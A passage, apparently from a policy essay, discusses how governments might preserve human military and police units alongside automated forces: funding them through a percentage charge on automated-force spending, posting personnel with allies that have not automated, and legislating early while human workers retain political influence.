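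A charge on the automated force could provide separate money for the human units. If a government spent $100 billion a year on its machines, a 1% charge would raise $1 billion, slightly more than one Guard infantry brigade costs to run. Revenue from a percentage charge would rise with prices, which Finland's old stockpile fee did not. But if the machines became cheaper, the charge would raise less, even though the country would need its human backup just as much.

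Posting people abroad would be the least reliable protection, because it would stop working once allies had automated too. Britain kept its submarine hunters in practice this way because four allies were still flying patrol aircraft. A country that automated its police early could cheaply send officers to serve with the police of a country that had not. By the time its allies had also automated, many countries would be looking for instructors at once.

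All these protections would be easier to establish early. *Position* urges governments to pass the AI tax it proposes before they lose their incentive to, and the same reasoning applies to a law on human units. Soldiers and police officers will have the most votes and the most colleagues to organize while they still do most of the work.
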